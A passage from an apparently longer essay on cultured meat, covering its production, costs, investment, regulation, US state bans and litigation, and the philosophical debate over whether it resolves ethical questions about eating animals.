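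The number of animals a company needs depends on how long its cells keep dividing. Most animal cells stop after a few dozen rounds, so the company has to take new samples from animals. Some lines, including certain chicken cells, divide indefinitely, and one bank of them could in principle supply a factory for years.

If cells double once a day, 10 million of them become about 330 billion in 15 days, or roughly a kilogram. Bacteria can double in about 20 minutes, so a few that get into the tank can ruin the batch long before harvest. The equipment therefore has to be very clean, which is part of the reason it costs so much.

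Harvested cells form a paste that can be used for nuggets or mince. A steak is harder to make because a lump of cultured cells lacks the blood vessels that feed the inner cells of living tissue. Companies can grow thin layers and press them together, or grow the cells on an edible framework called a scaffold. The Israeli company Aleph Farms uses a scaffold of plant protein for its beef, while Upside grows chicken without one, according to FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026).

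### The serum problem

The nutrient liquid, or growth medium, contains water, sugar, salts, vitamins and amino acids. Cells also need growth factors, which are proteins that prompt them to divide. Laboratories have traditionally supplied these by adding serum from cattle fetuses.

When abattoir workers slaughter a cow and find that she is pregnant, they remove the fetus, push a needle into its heart and draw out the blood. Once the blood has clotted, a laboratory separates off the clear liquid, the serum. A fetus yields about half a litre at most. It is unclear whether a fetus late in pregnancy could feel the needle.

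Farmers do not breed cows for serum, so buying a bottle probably causes few extra deaths. But an industry that relied on it could never replace slaughter. Serum is also expensive and varies from batch to batch, so companies have a commercial reason to do without it. The Dutch scientist Mark Post used serum to make the first cultured burger in 2013. Companies can now instead buy growth factors that engineered microbes produce, much as drug companies make insulin. The American company Good Meat has developed a serum-free medium, which regulators in Singapore approved in January 2023. No American rule requires companies to give up serum, so buyers who care have to ask how a product was made.

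### What it has cost so far

Almost all the recent figures come from companies or their supporters. The recent figures in the table are from *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) by Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to farmed meat.

| Date | Product | Cost given | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Post's beef burger, 142 g | €250,000 | €1.76 million |
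| October 2016 | One chicken nugget from the company now called Upside | about $15,000 (Friedrich's guess) | unknown |
| December 2025 | Beef from Mosa Meat, Post's company | about €8 a pound | about €18 |
| September 2026 | Salmon from Wildtype, a Californian company | under $10 a pound, inputs only | under $22 |

Friedrich calculated the third figure himself by dividing the cost of the 2013 burger by 100,000, the factor by which Mosa Meat said it had cut costs. The burger cost about €1,760 a gram, so the result is 1.76 cents a gram, or about €8 a pound. That figure depends on what Mosa Meat counted. The 2013 sum covered a research project, and the company's costs may or may not include wages, rent and the price of the tanks.

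Even a very large percentage cut in costs can leave cultured meat more expensive than ordinary meat. Upside's chief executive, Uma Valeti, says the company has cut its costs by 99.99%. If that applied to the $15,000 nugget, a nugget would now cost $1.50, still several times the price of an ordinary one.

Even allowing for these doubts, the cost has fallen enormously. Mosa Meat's figure is not far above the price of beef mince in a European supermarket, although the supermarket price also covers packaging, transport and the shop's margin.

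### Can it match the price of ordinary meat?

Two analyses published in 2021 gave very different estimates of what cultured meat would cost. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft, in work that the Good Food Institute helped to commission, found that costs could fall to about $2.50 a pound by 2030. David Humbird, an American chemical engineer funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated about $17 to $23 a pound ($37 to $51 a kilogram) even for a large plant. He concluded that cultured meat would probably be too expensive to be an ordinary food.

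Humbird's main reasons were biological. Animal cells grow slowly and release waste that eventually stops their growth, so a tank can hold only a limited number. They also lack the tough walls that protect yeast, so vigorous stirring damages them, which limits the size of the tank. A brewery can produce far more yeast from a tank than a meat company can produce muscle. Humbird also expected pure amino acids, growth factors and contamination-proof buildings to remain expensive. The optimists assumed that companies could use cheaper food-grade ingredients and make growth factors cheaply.

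Friedrich argues that the pessimists' assumptions have turned out to be wrong, one by one. Justin Kolbeck, a co-founder of Wildtype, told him that the recipe is finished and that only low volume keeps the price up. Zak Weston, of the non-profit Food System Innovations, has reviewed cost analyses from five companies and told Friedrich that, with today's cells and media, their products could match or beat the price of the meat they imitate "if produced in commercial-scale facilities".

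That condition is the main point in dispute. Cells that grow well in a small tank may do worse in a large one, and Humbird's argument was largely about why. The companies that supplied the five analyses need investors to believe them. Weston's judgement is still better evidence than a press release, because he compared several sets of figures. But the only conclusive test is to build a large plant and publish its accounts.

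In 2021 the journalist Joe Fassler reported an estimate that supplying a tenth of the world's meat as cultured meat by 2030 would take 4,000 large factories and cost at least $1.8 trillion, or $450 million per factory.

### Blending with plants

Companies can reduce the cost by using fewer animal cells. The table uses Humbird's lower estimate of $37 a kilogram for cells and an assumed cost of $3 a kilogram for plant ingredients.

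| Share of animal cells | Cost of ingredients per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 100% | $37.00 |
| 50% | $20.00 |
| 10% | $6.40 |
| 3% | $4.02 |

The last row describes the shredded chicken that Good Meat began selling from a butcher's freezer in Singapore in 2024. It was 3% chicken cells, and plant protein made up most of the rest. Upside's first fillet, sold through a restaurant, was almost entirely chicken cells. The term "cultured meat" therefore covers both products made almost entirely of animal cells and products that contain very few.

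Jaydee Hanson, of the Center for Food Safety in Washington, told FoodNavigator that most products sold as cultivated meat in the United States are engineered soy products. The Center has long criticised the industry and may define a soy product more broadly than companies do. But the general claim is plausible, because adding soy lowers the cost of a product.

Blending need not be deceptive, since a small amount of cultured fat may give a plant-based sausage most of the flavour that people miss. Mission Barns, another Californian company, makes meatballs that combine cultured pork fat with plant protein. But buyers need to know the proportions, and a label with only the word "cultivated" does not give them.

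### The fall in investment

From 2021 to 2023, cultured meat and seafood companies raised more than $2.5 billion, according to Flynn, who cites the Good Food Institute. The investors included Tyson Foods and JBS, two of the world's largest meat companies. If each large factory costs $450 million, that would have paid for only five or six.

Investment in cultured meat fell from about $1.4 billion in 2021 to about $0.2 billion in 2023, according to the institute's annual figures, and it fell again in 2024. Some companies have closed, and others have cut their research.

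Friedrich blames slow regulators, the state bans, the European Union's failure to approve any product and the difficulty of raising money for buildings. He thinks the science has kept improving and that the shortage of money now holds it back. His account is partly convincing, since a ban makes a company less attractive to investors however good its meat is. But investment had already fallen steeply by the end of 2023, before any American state had a ban. Investors may also doubt that the meat will be cheap enough, perhaps because they have read Humbird or seen early companies miss their own deadlines.

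FoodNavigator reports, citing the Good Food Institute, that more than 140 companies worldwide were still working on cultured meat, seafood or ingredients for them at the end of 2025.

### Where companies may sell it

In December 2020 Singapore became the first country to allow sales of cultured meat, when it approved chicken from Good Meat's parent company. Israel cleared Aleph Farms' beef in 2024. In 2025 the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand approved quail cells from the Australian company Vow, which sells its products to restaurants.

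In the United States, the FDA reviews the cells and how a company grows them. For poultry and livestock, the Department of Agriculture then inspects the processing and approves the labels. The FDA can write that it has "no questions" about a company's finding that its food is safe, but it does not formally approve products. Upside received such a letter and the department's permission, then began distributing its chicken in California. Wildtype needed only the FDA's review for its salmon, because the department does not oversee most fish.

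A company that wants to sell cultured meat in the European Union needs EU approval, and none had received it by September 2026. In December 2023, Italy banned the production and sale of food from animal cell cultures, with fines of €10,000 to €60,000, or more for large companies. The ban removed no products from sale, because such food was already illegal to sell there. If the EU approves a product, Italy will have to justify blocking it, because the EU is a common market.

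Britain has been negotiating to bring its food rules back into line with the EU's, which could have left decisions about cultured meat to the EU. In *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*, Astley (2026) reports that Britain keeps responsibility for assessing the meat's safety under a deal agreed in November 2026. Astley writes for the Good Food Institute's European branch, which wanted this result. British regulators could therefore allow a product before the EU does, though approval is not guaranteed.

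### The American bans

Eight states have banned sales of cultured meat, three of them temporarily. The table is based mainly on Stone, Christopherson and Whitest's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*, with details from Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium* and The Food Institute's *The State of Cultivated Meat*.

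| State | Ban ends | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | No end date | A misdemeanour; restaurants risk their permits and fines of up to $5,000 |
| Alabama | No end date | Allows research by universities and government bodies |
| Mississippi | No end date | Up to $500 and three months in jail; the state also bans cultured dairy |
| Montana | No end date | No exception for research |
| Nebraska | No end date | Also covers importing, promoting and displaying it |
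| Indiana | 30 June 2027 | Packages must then carry the words "This is an imitation meat product" |
| Texas | 1 September 2027 | Covers sales |
| South Dakota | 30 June 2031 | Up to 30 days in jail and a $500 fine |

Louisiana has also passed a ban, but it takes effect only if the Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional. Twenty-one states regulate the labels on cultured meat or other substitutes, which is a milder way to keep shoppers from buying these products by accident.

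### Why legislators banned it

The politicians behind the bans talk mostly about farmers. When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed the first ban in May 2024, he said "We will save our beef" and spoke of investing in local farmers and ranchers, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit That Claims Florida's Ban*. He also said he was fighting a plan by the "global elite" to make people eat meat from a petri dish, or bugs. A sponsor of the Texas bill told the state's House that the goal was "to protect our agriculture industry". That quotation comes from the Institute for Justice (2025), the non-profit law firm representing Upside and Wildtype, and it helps their case.

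Some of these politicians have a direct interest. Florida's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, who pushed for the ban, owns a farm, according to WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, asked for his state's ban, and his family has one of the country's largest pig businesses.

Simpson also calls the products "untested", according to Southeast AgNet's *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge* (2026). Nobody has tracked the health of people who eat cultured meat over decades, and FoodNavigator found no studies that show harm and none that conclusively rule it out. For someone waiting for better evidence, a temporary ban would make more sense than one with no end date, which would not lift automatically even if the results were reassuring.

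California's legislators gave very different reasons for banning octopus farming, beginning with the animal's intelligence. But both kinds of ban stop an industry before it has local employees and customers to defend it. No company made cultured meat in Florida when the state banned it.

South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed a permanent ban in February 2026. He said that he would not eat cultured meat himself, but that banning a lawful, federally regulated food was against the state's values. He then signed the five-year ban listed in the table, which is hard to reconcile with that principle.

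Scott-Reid (2025) reports in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out* that some ranchers also oppose the bans. Ranchers who are confident that people prefer beef have little to fear from clearly labelled cultured meat, and may not want legislators to get used to banning meats they dislike. The Meat Institute, which represents large meat companies, also opposed Florida's bill. Some of those companies might like to sell cultured meat themselves.

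### The court cases

Upside sued Florida in 2024, arguing first that federal law overrides the state's ban. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 bars states from adding their own requirements about a poultry plant's "premises, facilities and operations", or about ingredients. Upside argued that banning cultured chicken amounts to banning a production method and an ingredient, the cells.

On 23 March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected this argument. Brasher wrote for the court that Florida had banned a product without telling Upside how to make it. He added that no recipe book would list "chicken cells" as an ingredient of fried chicken. Other appeals courts had already used similar reasoning to let states ban horsemeat and foie gras from force-fed birds.

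Brasher had to distinguish the case from a 2012 one in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on pigs too sick or injured to walk. The law required slaughterhouses to kill such pigs humanely at once and banned them from selling the meat. It was struck down because it told slaughterhouses how to handle animals on their own premises. A state may therefore ban a whole category of meat, but it has much less freedom to decide how federally inspected slaughterhouses treat animals.

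The court only refused to suspend the ban while the lawsuit continues, and it assumed, without deciding, that cultured chicken counts as poultry. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* (2026), Upside's claim under the dormant Commerce Clause is still before the district court. This rule, which courts derive from the Constitution, prevents states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or excessively burdening trade between states.

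The politicians' remarks about protecting farmers suggest that Florida wanted to shield local producers from competition. But the ban treats Floridian and Californian makers of cultured meat alike. Upside has to show that cultured chicken competes with ordinary chicken and that the ban favours Florida's farmers. Judge Mark Walker let the claim proceed in April 2025, but warned that the evidence might support neither point, according to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026).

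A 2023 Supreme Court decision may help Florida. The court upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. But the pork producers had conceded that California was not discriminating against them, and Upside has not conceded this about Florida. Animal advocates who want states to keep out crated pork or farmed octopus rely on the same power to ban sales, so they may not want Upside to win too broadly.

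Wildtype and Upside sued Texas the day after its ban began, asking the court to stop the state from enforcing it against their salmon and chicken (*Wildtype v. Texas Complaint*, 2025). In January 2026 a judge refused to block enforcement, partly because the companies had little business in Texas to lose, according to the National Agricultural Law Center (2026). He dismissed the argument about poultry law but let the Commerce Clause claim continue. The companies appealed (Institute for Justice, *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief*, 2026). The ban expires in September 2027, which may be before the courts decide whether it was lawful.

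## Cultured meat as an answer to the moral question

If cultured meat becomes cheap and the bans expire or fail in court, Caplan and Huemer could eat the same burger without agreeing on how much a cow's pain matters, because no cow would have suffered for it. McMahan would not have to weigh the years of life an animal loses when it is killed, and Kagan would not have to decide whether hens rank below rabbits. If people can get what they want without harming an animal, they don't need to know how intelligent it must be to be spared.

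Philosophers made the moral case for cultured meat before anyone could buy it. Hopkins and Dacey (2008) suggested that developing it might be a moral obligation. Schaefer and Savulescu (2014), in *The Ethics of Producing In Vitro Meat*, argue that replacing factory farms with laboratories would spare animals about as much suffering as converting everyone to vegetarianism. They think cultured meat would particularly help people who would like to be vegetarians but enjoy meat too much to give it up.

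Cultured meat would make the moral disagreement about animals matter less when people choose what to eat, but it would not show who is right. It would also leave open how companies may treat the animals that supply the cells and what people may eat until the product is widely available.

### The animals that supply the cells

Advocates say that a biopsy, which takes a small tissue sample from a living animal, is painless. But the animal has not agreed to it, and defenders of animal rights such as Regan hold that nobody may use an animal merely as a means, however great the benefit.

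Schaefer and Savulescu reply that medicine already has rules for subjects who cannot consent. Researchers may include children in a study that will not benefit them if the risk is minimal and a parent agrees. By analogy, a company could take cells from an animal if a responsible caretaker agreed, the biopsy was safe and left little scarring, and the animal lived in the open and received something it liked in return. Companies could also take cells from animals that had already died. Mark Post met none of these conditions when he made the first cultured burger, because his cells came from an animal on its way to slaughter.

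Lo Sapio, in *The Ethics Of Cultivated Meat*, appeals to the presumed consent of a cow who gains the power to understand and speak. Asked whether she would accept a painless biopsy once a year to save herself and every other animal from slaughter, she says yes. She probably would, but only because people are threatening to kill her. Once slaughter had ended, a company would have to offer her a better reason, such as a good life on its pasture. It would also have to decide what happens to her when her cells are no longer useful. If it sent its old donors to the abattoir, it would continue, on a small scale, the slaughter it claimed to replace.

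These demands are modest and don't depend on intelligence. In the comparison with children, a cow's inability to consent is a reason for more protection.

### Does it still treat animals as food?

Some vegans object to cultured meat even if no donor animal suffers. Rossi (2020), in *Under Discussion*, sets out their argument that animals have dignity, meaning a worth that demands respect, and that people cannot respect animals while seeing them as edible. On this view, selling cultured meat undermines respect for animals because it encourages people to see them as edible.

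Rossi takes a reply from David Chauvet, who distinguishes two meanings of "edible", what people *can* eat and what they *may* eat. Cultured beef will remind people that they can eat cattle, but they know they can eat humans too and respect one another anyway. The objection works only if cultured beef also persuades people that they may eat cattle. Rossi doubts that it will, because companies present it as the ethical alternative and the first buyers will mostly be people with doubts about slaughter. This is less convincing for later buyers, who may choose it because it is cheap. But most of them already think they may eat cattle, so cultured beef would not change their view.

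Andersson and Garcia (2024), in *What is the beef with cultivated meat?*, make a different complaint. They compare growing meat from an animal's cells with making a fake explicit video of somebody, which violates the victim's bodily integrity even though nobody touches them. The comparison is weak. A person minds the video because she has an idea of how others see her, and there is no evidence that a cow has one. Intelligence is relevant to this harm in Rachels's sense, because it affects whether an image can humiliate the individual it shows.

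Andersson and Garcia also borrow an example from Bob Fischer and Burkay Ozturk, a lampshade made to look like human skin. It harms nobody, but enjoying it shows a callous attitude to human bodies, and they think enjoying imitation flesh shows a similar attitude to animals. They recognize that this argument might also condemn violent video games, and they answer that an imitation gets worse as it gets closer to the real thing. Oat milk is fine, plant-based burgers that taste a lot like beef are more doubtful but still permissible, and cultured meat is too close. But cultured meat will draw people away from slaughtered meat only if it is a good imitation, so by this standard the product that would save the most animals is also the most objectionable. Andersson and Garcia accept that eating cultured meat is better than eating factory-farmed meat, so their objection mainly concerns people who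 would otherwise eat foods such as beans.

Companies could also grow meat from human cells. Schaefer and Savulescu discuss Frederick Ferré's view that eating human flesh is wrong because it disrespects beings with extraordinary mental powers. Someone who accepted this view could eat cultured beef but refuse cultured human flesh because humans are cleverer than cattle. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that the tank contains no human being to disrespect. Lo Sapio even suggests that human cells might be preferable, since only humans can consent to give them. Most people would be disgusted by cultured human meat, but probably not for Ferré's reason, since they would be no less disgusted by meat grown from the cells of a newborn baby, who lacks those mental powers.

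### Doing it for selfish reasons

If cultured meat succeeds, most people will probably switch because it is cheap or healthy. Bramble (2017), in *Lab-grown meat could let humanity ignore a serious moral failing*, worries that this would end the harm but not the indifference that allowed it. People who never became curious about what factory farming is like for a pig may be just as incurious about the next group in need, and easier for a bad leader to manipulate. Bramble still thinks people should probably embrace cultured meat, because the benefit to animals is likely to outweigh this risk.

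The philosophers Josh May and Victor Kumar expect the opposite effect. In *The Promise of Lab-Grown Meat*, they argue that people play down the minds of farm animals because they want to keep eating the animals. Once cultured meat removes that motive, they argue, people will see more clearly what happens on farms and come to oppose it.

The experiments on pork eaters give May and Kumar's prediction some support. If Piazza and Loughnan's participants valued clever pigs less than equally clever tapirs because they ate pigs, then people who stop eating pork should come to value pigs more. The prediction is plausible but unproven until researchers test it by asking the same people how much they value pigs before and after they stop. One of May and Kumar's historical examples is also doubtful. They say that kerosene helped opposition to whaling. York, in *Troublesome Trends in Meat Consumption*,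 reports that the rise of petroleum greatly expanded whaling, partly because ships that burned fossil fuel caught whales more easily.

### Money, effort and the excuse to wait

Andersson and Garcia worry mainly about resources. Cultured meat companies raised more than $300 million in 2020, and a charity that distributes mosquito nets saves a life for about $5,500. The same money could therefore have saved more than 54,000 people. They also think some of the money would do more for animals if campaigners used it to promote vegan diets and make them easier to follow.

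Most of the money for cultured meat came from investors who hoped for a profit and would not otherwise have bought mosquito nets, so the comparison is weaker than it would be if the money had come from a fund for good causes. Some resources could move to plant-based food. A flavour scientist can work on either product, though an expert in growing animal tissue is less likely to switch. The objection is therefore strongest against charities and governments, which can choose where to spend.

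Even for them, the choice depends on how well persuasion works, and the evidence is not encouraging. People committed to meat avoid information about the minds of the animals they eat. In a survey of American shoppers described below, reading about animal welfare barely changed which burger people preferred. A charity that doesn't know which method will work has good reason to support both.

The promise of cultured meat may also lead some people to put off changing their diet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one meat eater in a hundred would give up meat today but decides to wait for cultured meat, which arrives in ten years. The delay adds a tenth of a year's slaughter (1% × 10 years). If cultured meat then replaces 10% of slaughtered meat, it makes up the loss in a year. If it replaces only 1%, that takes ten years, and if it never arrives, the loss is permanent. Many of those who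 say they are waiting might never have changed anyway, which would make the loss smaller.

Waiting for cultured meat is a poor excuse for eating pork, whatever the totals, because beans are already on sale. Someone who says that only the lack of cultured meat stops them from giving up pork has accepted that they ought to give it up. By the stopgap argument, they also have a reason to help make cultured meat available and to eat less pork in the meantime. People who don't think eating pork is wrong are not making an excuse, and for them the old dispute about pigs is still open.

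Supporters can also treat cultured meat as provisional. The philosopher Josh Milburn told Slaughter Free America, in *Philosopher discusses cellular agriculture*, that it could be a step toward a more just society. Chauvet similarly thinks that respect for animals will come gradually, and that cultured meat could be one of the steps even if it does not teach respect.

### Far fewer farm animals

The world has roughly a billion cattle, and most would never have been born if nobody ate beef. Someone who thinks a farm animal's good life is worth having might regret their absence, and Zangwill's argument for eating meat relies on a similar thought.

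Regret that fewer farm animals would exist makes no sense for most chickens, whose lives are miserable. McMahan's point that a cow is no worse off for never existing still applies to animals with better lives. Schaefer and Savulescu allow that happy cattle might make the world better, even if the cattle themselves are not better off for existing. But a duty to create as many happy animals as possible would make vegetarianism wrong, and if it covered humans too, it would oblige people to have as many happy children as they could.

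Schaefer and Savulescu also point out that the argument for eating happy animals assumes that farmers could not otherwise afford to keep them. If cultured meat cost less than meat from well-kept animals, people could eat it and spend the difference on reserves where animals lived out their natural lives. They admit that people might well keep the money instead. There would then be fewer happy cattle, but the reason would be people's reluctance to pay for them, not the cultured meat. Some traditional farms would probably survive, since some customers will always want meat from an animal.

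### Would it replace slaughtered meat?

All this assumes that a cultured burger replaces one made from a slaughtered animal. It could instead replace a bean burger, which would save no animals, or people could eat it in addition to everything they eat now.

York, a sociologist, studied whether people eat less of some meats when they eat more of others. Between 1961 and 2013, the world's consumption of poultry per person rose fivefold, and its consumption of fish and other seafood doubled. In his analysis of national figures over that period, neither increase noticeably changed how much of other meats people ate. York calls this a displacement paradox and has found similar patterns elsewhere. For example, fish farming has not reduced the catch of wild fish.

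In *Pushing chicken and fish doesn't cut into beef*, York gave the University of Oregon an example of how this can happen. If some people drive less, petrol gets cheaper and other people drive more. Similarly, if some people switched to cultured beef, ordinary beef might get cheaper, and other people would buy more. York concludes that governments need to restrain the most harmful products, perhaps by cutting subsidies, as well as letting people choose alternatives.

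American figures seem to show the reverse. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the supply of beef fell 42%, from 88.8 pounds per person in 1976 to 51.5 pounds in 2014. Chicken overtook beef in 2010, according to the agency's *Chicken leads U.S. per person availability of meat over last decade*. But by 2021 beef had risen again to 56.2 pounds, compared with 68.1 for chicken.

The two findings can both be right. York looked at many countries, including some where people were getting richer and could afford more of everything. Americans already ate so much meat that extra chicken had to replace something. Beef may also have declined for other reasons, such as worries about health. World totals don't show whether chicken replaced beef. *The expansion of plant-based meat and its impacts on climate and food security* reports a rise of 165% for poultry and 23% for beef between 1990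 and 2013. The world's population grew by about a third in those years, so beef per person fell a little, but it might have fallen without the extra chicken.

Chicken is also an imperfect precedent because it does not taste like beef. Cultured beef is supposed to, so it should compete with beef more directly. But Americans who switched from beef to chicken switched to a cheaper meat and caused far more animals to die, so their switch is no evidence that people change meats for the animals' sake.

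### What shoppers say they would choose

Hardly anyone has been able to buy cultured meat, so there are no useful sales figures, and researchers have to ask people to imagine it. Asioli, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Valuation of Meat Alternatives and Labeling Policies*, surveyed 1,164 Americans in spring 2024. Each person answered ten questions, picking the best and worst of four burgers each time. One group received no extra information, and the other three first read about the effects of meat on the environment, health or animals. The researchers used the answers to estimate the share of people who would prefer each of ten burgers. The table shows the percentages for the five most popular.

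| Burger | No information | Environment | Health | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 63.2 | 62.9 | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Hybrid of meat and plants | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| Mushroom | 9.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Plant-based | 5.4 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Cultured | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

Cultured meat's share stayed below 7%, and none of the information changed it by a statistically significant amount. Ordinary meat's share was a percentage point higher in the group that read about animal welfare. This fits Bramble's fear that if people do switch, it will not be for the animals' sake.

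What the 5% would otherwise eat matters more than the size of the group. If they would otherwise divide like everybody else, 67% of them would have ordinary meat (63.2 ÷ 94.6), so about two in three cultured burgers would replace one made from a slaughtered animal. The true figure could be lower, because people who like plant-based meat are also more likely to like the idea of cultured meat. It could also be higher, because when Asioli and colleagues asked people to sort the burgers by similarity, they grouped the cultured burger with meat and the plant-based burger with mushroom, seitan and tempeh.

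Other surveys are somewhat more encouraging. In one by the Good Food Institute, which promotes cultured meat, 26% of Americans initially said they were likely to buy it, according to the trade publication Protein Production Technology. After they read a detailed description, that share rose by ten percentage points on average, with most of the increase coming from people who had been unsure. One of the most appealing phrases was "100% real meat", which emphasizes the resemblance that Andersson and Garcia object to. But *Consumers' valuation for cultured meat* (2025), a Chinese experiment with 571 participants, found that people were unwilling to pay extra for cultured chicken.

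Price is therefore likely to matter more than argument. Respondents in the American burger survey didn't taste anything, so their answers are a poor guide to what people will do when the meat is cheap and familiar.

The benefit also depends on which meat a company replaces. For the reasons in Anna's example, a company that wants to spare as many animals as possible should start with chicken, but one that wants to cut carbon emissions should start with beef.

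### Other ways out

People who want to avoid deciding how intelligent an animal must be to deserve moral consideration have other options, and some are available now. The table compares them with cultured meat.

| Way out | Animals it still harms | Does it depend on ranking animals by intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultured meat | A few donors, perhaps | Hardly at all |
| Plant-based diet | Wild animals in crop fields | No |
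| Higher-welfare farming | Every animal the farmer kills | Usually, to justify the killing |
| Eating only animals such as mussels | Mussels, if they feel anything | No, except as evidence of sentience |

A plant-based diet avoids the question as completely as cultured meat does and requires no new technology. Ploughing and pesticides kill wild animals, but farm animals eat crops too, and the sugar and amino acids for cultured meat also come largely from crops. However, most people do not want to give up meat, and some animals cannot. Andersson and Garcia note that cats have to eat meat, and suggest that pets should get cultured meat first.

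Higher-welfare farming is the option that depends most on a view about animals' minds. Its defenders usually justify the killing by saying that an animal with no long-term plans loses little by dying, or that another can replace it. This defence relies on the animals' lack of foresight, so a discovery that cattle or pigs look further ahead than people thought would weaken it. Good farming also costs more. Schaefer and Savulescu point out that farms use cages and cramped sheds because they make meat cheap, so well-kept animals could supply only part of the meat people eat now.

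Mussels are animals, but they have only small clusters of nerve cells and no brain. Farmers can grow them on ropes in the sea, where they filter their food from the water and need no feed. The case for eating them is that they are probably not sentient, and their inability to solve puzzles is only a small part of the evidence for that. The case does not automatically extend to relatives such as scallops, which have dozens of eyes and can swim away from predators.

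The uncertainty matters because a portion may contain 25 mussels, whereas a portion of chicken is about a tenth of a bird. If only deaths count, mussels are the better choice as long as each one matters less than 1/250 as much as a chicken (0.1 ÷ 25). Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that mussels are sentient, and that a sentient mussel would matter a tenth as much as a chicken, should give each mussel 1/1000 of a chicken's moral weight and choose the mussels. At a 5% chance, the two portions are about equal, and the beans are better than either.
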